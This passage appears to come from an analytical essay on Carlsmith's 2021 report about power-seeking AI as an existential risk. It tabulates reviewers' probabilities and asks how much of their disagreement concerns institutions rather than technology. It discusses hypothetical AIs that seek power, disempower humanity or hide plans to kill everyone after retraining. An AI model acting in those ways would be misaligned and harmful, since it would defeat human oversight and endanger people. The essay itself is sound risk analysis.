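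More people have given numbers for an older argument. In a report he wrote while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AIs that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He split the danger from them into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

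1. Timing: by 2070, people will be able to build such AIs at an affordable cost (65%).
2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to build them (80%).
3. Alignment: it will be much harder to build AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to release (40%).
4. Damage: some of the released AIs will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
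5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss will destroy most of what humanity's future could have been worth (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report and give their own probabilities. The table leaves out one anonymous computer scientist who skipped a premise and may have misread another.

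| | Timing | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | More than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
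| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

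The overall figures don't always equal the product of the premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall figure at 65%. Soares's multiply to 69%, and he gets 77% from a three-premise version of the argument.

Logarithms can divide these gaps as in the invented example. Soares's product is about 13.4 times Carlsmith's, and his probability for the alignment premise is 2.25 times Carlsmith's, so that premise accounts for ln 2.25 ÷ ln 13.4, or 31% of the gap. The next table shows the same calculation for five reviewers, three more worried than Carlsmith and two less worried. It uses the products of their six numbers, and some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

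| Share of the gap with Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | 10% | 8% | 0% | 42% | 30% |
| Incentives | 9% | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Alignment | 31% | 29% | 36% | 0% | 39% |
| Damage | 15% | 15% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 33% | 40% | 39% | 30% | 11% |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 1% | 0% | 28% | 9% |

The people who are more worried than Carlsmith differ from him mostly over the premises about alignment, damage and disempowerment. Those three premises account for 79% of the gap for Soares, 85% for Kokotajlo and 93% for Lifland, but they are also the three that mix institutional judgments with technical ones.

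The alignment premise is partly technical and partly about what companies will find attractive to release. Carlsmith thought that regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash would make AIs of doubtful alignment less attractive, while competition and careless developers would have the opposite effect. His 35% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage depends partly on people responding well to earlier warning shots and on the AIs having limited abilities. The disempowerment premise depends on how powerful the AIs are and on whether the world "gets its act together" after the damage.

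The other three premises are mostly about technology, economics and values, though a long pause could also affect the timing. Disagreement about institutions could therefore explain between almost none and about 79% of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. If half of the disagreement about each mixed premise were about institutions, the share would be about 40%.

The division is a little clearer for the anonymous engineer, who gave the alignment premise 80%, twice Carlsmith's figure and close to Soares's 90%, yet ended up at 2% overall. The total was that low because the engineer gave the damage premise only 10%, optimistic that warning shots and the corrections that followed would prevent really serious failures. With Soares's 95% for that premise, the total would have been about 22%. The engineer looks like a moderate who agrees with a pessimist about alignment but disagrees about the response,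 although that response would have to include technical fixes that work.

Garfinkel is nearly the opposite case. He differs most from Carlsmith on alignment, which he thought 15% likely to be a serious problem, partly because training AIs not to seek power might be easy in practice. That reason depends little on how good governments are.

### What Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith about alignment was over what developers would find attractive to release. He expected the final stretch to resemble *Catch-22*, the comic novel about wartime incompetence, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, in which soldiers dutifully carry out a mission.

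One of his examples was an AI that draws up plans to kill everyone. Its developers retrain it until it seems to have stopped, even though safety researchers warn that this will only hide the problem. Carlsmith thought that if the head of a leading company literally saw such a plan, the reaction would be much bigger. He agreed that Soares was more pessimistic about the world's competence than he was, but added that some kinds of incompetence might help. People can be irrationally suspicious of new technology, as with nuclear power, and overreact to small accidents.

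Soares also said that his argument works even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, as long as it takes longer than the period between one team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody releasing one. Lengthening that period would take a huge coordination effort, which he thought civilization couldn't manage. So a good part of his 90% is a forecast about institutions, even though it appears under "alignment".

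Soares's exchange with Carlsmith about warning shots suggests that trusting governments more would not make Soares a moderate. Carlsmith imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before somebody stopped it by shutting down the internet. He could readily picture this leading to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares conceded that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't expect one to happen. He thought an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, leaving no survivors to learn from it.

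In that case, as in the invented example, the technical belief determines whether the institutional one matters. Soares expects few disasters on this scale, so adopting Carlsmith's confidence that governments would respond to them would barely change his estimate. Carlsmith expects plenty of warnings before the worst failures, so his estimate could rise a lot if he adopted Soares's distrust of governments.

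Carlsmith explained the gap by saying that he was somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many things, and that the differences added up. He listed eight, including how easy alignment is, how quickly AI takes off, how competent civilization is and whether people could correct a failure. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his estimate differed from Carlsmith's 5% mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies. A remedy could be a technical method or a law, so his remark doesn't settle much about the role of institutions either. He also called the difference tiny compared with their uncertainty.

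### One belief in several premises

Soares objected more generally that if you split any prediction into n steps and are reasonably unsure about each, you will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need several things to go a particular way, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. An example is the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

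Soares thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (he said that these weren't his real numbers), the chance of survival is 22.5%. A perfect research culture would raise it only to 37.5%. In Carlsmith's version, institutions that reliably prevented the trillion-dollar failures would reduce the risk from these scenarios to zero, however hard alignment was. How important institutions seem therefore depends partly on the structure of the argument, and not just on the probabilities used.

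A single belief can also affect how likely someone thinks several premises are. Carlsmith listed "general civilizational incompetence" among the main factors that could make many of them true together. To take invented numbers, suppose the alignment, damage and disempowerment premises are each 80% likely in an incompetent civilization and 20% likely in a competent one. Someone certain of incompetence would put the chance of all three at 0.8³ ≈ 51%, while someone certain of competence would put it at 0.2³ = 0.8%.

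These two people disagree only about institutions, and that makes their estimates differ by a factor of 64. But a table like the ones above would show three separate, equally large disagreements, none with "institutions" in its name, so it would hide the cause of the gap.

Someone who thought the two kinds of civilization equally likely might also get the total wrong. Each premise on its own would be 50% likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. The right answer is 26%, the average of the totals for the two kinds of civilization (51% and 0.8%). It is higher because the first failure is a sign that civilization is incompetent, which makes later failures more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, since each assumes the earlier premises are true, but people find it hard to imagine being certain of something they doubt.

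Beliefs may move together for the less respectable reason that people got them all from one person. Carlsmith pointed out that the difficulty of alignment doesn't seem to have much to do with how well civilization responds to it. The best link he could find was that someone might think Yudkowsky is right in general. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky may adopt his opinions about takeoff, alignment and governments all at once. It would then be a little artificial to ask which of the three made that reader a pessimist.

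### A survey from 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, though individual answers ranged from about 1% to 98%.

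The difference between a person's two answers partly reflects the risk they think would remain even with enough research, so it gives some evidence of what they expect from institutions. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but that humanity needed a major effort on a much broader range of things. Another answered 26% and 66%, partly because whoever built the AI might apply a known solution badly or not at all, and anyone who did use it might lose out to competitors. But that respondent also gave a technical reason for the difference, which was that alignment might be impossible.

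The first question is also partly about institutions, because doing too little research is an institutional failure. Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which civilization put in as much research effort as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. A respondent who answered 25% and 30% noted that such a civilization would have to be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and that this willingness alone would remove most of the risk.

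The survey also shows that a pessimist can misjudge other experts' views. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who did technical or strategy research at those organizations did so. He thought opinions had probably shifted since 2017, but the result also made him doubt his original claim somewhat.

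### How far to trust the old numbers

The estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers are rough. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers for a loose sense of their opinions about imprecisely defined claims. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, his total varied from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Lifland's 30% falls inside the wider range, and dividing the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's to the nearest percentage point gives a false impression of precision.

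The sample is also small. Of the eleven reviewers in the table, only Soares and Kokotajlo put the risk above 50%. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is among the published reviewers.

Timing is the most obviously outdated premise. In 2021 Wallace gave a 10% chance that people could build these AIs by 2070, whereas Christiano now thinks superintelligence could be a year away (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Setting the timing premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises Wallace's risk estimate from 2% to 17%, Carlsmith's from 5% to 8% and Soares's from 69% to 81%. Wallace's estimate, which was lower than Carlsmith's, becomes about twice as high, even though his views on alignment and governments stay the same.

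Soares said he would give much better odds if such AIs arrived after 2070, presumably because people would have longer to prepare. So anyone who now expects them within a few years should probably reconsider all the later premises too, especially if they were counting on decades of research or slow improvements in the law.

A change in someone's total doesn't reveal much about their view of institutions either. Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do far more. If he had raised that premise from 40% to 80%, his total would have gone from 5% to just over 10% even if his opinion of governments hadn't changed. Somebody who lost faith in governments after COVID-19 could have made the same revision.
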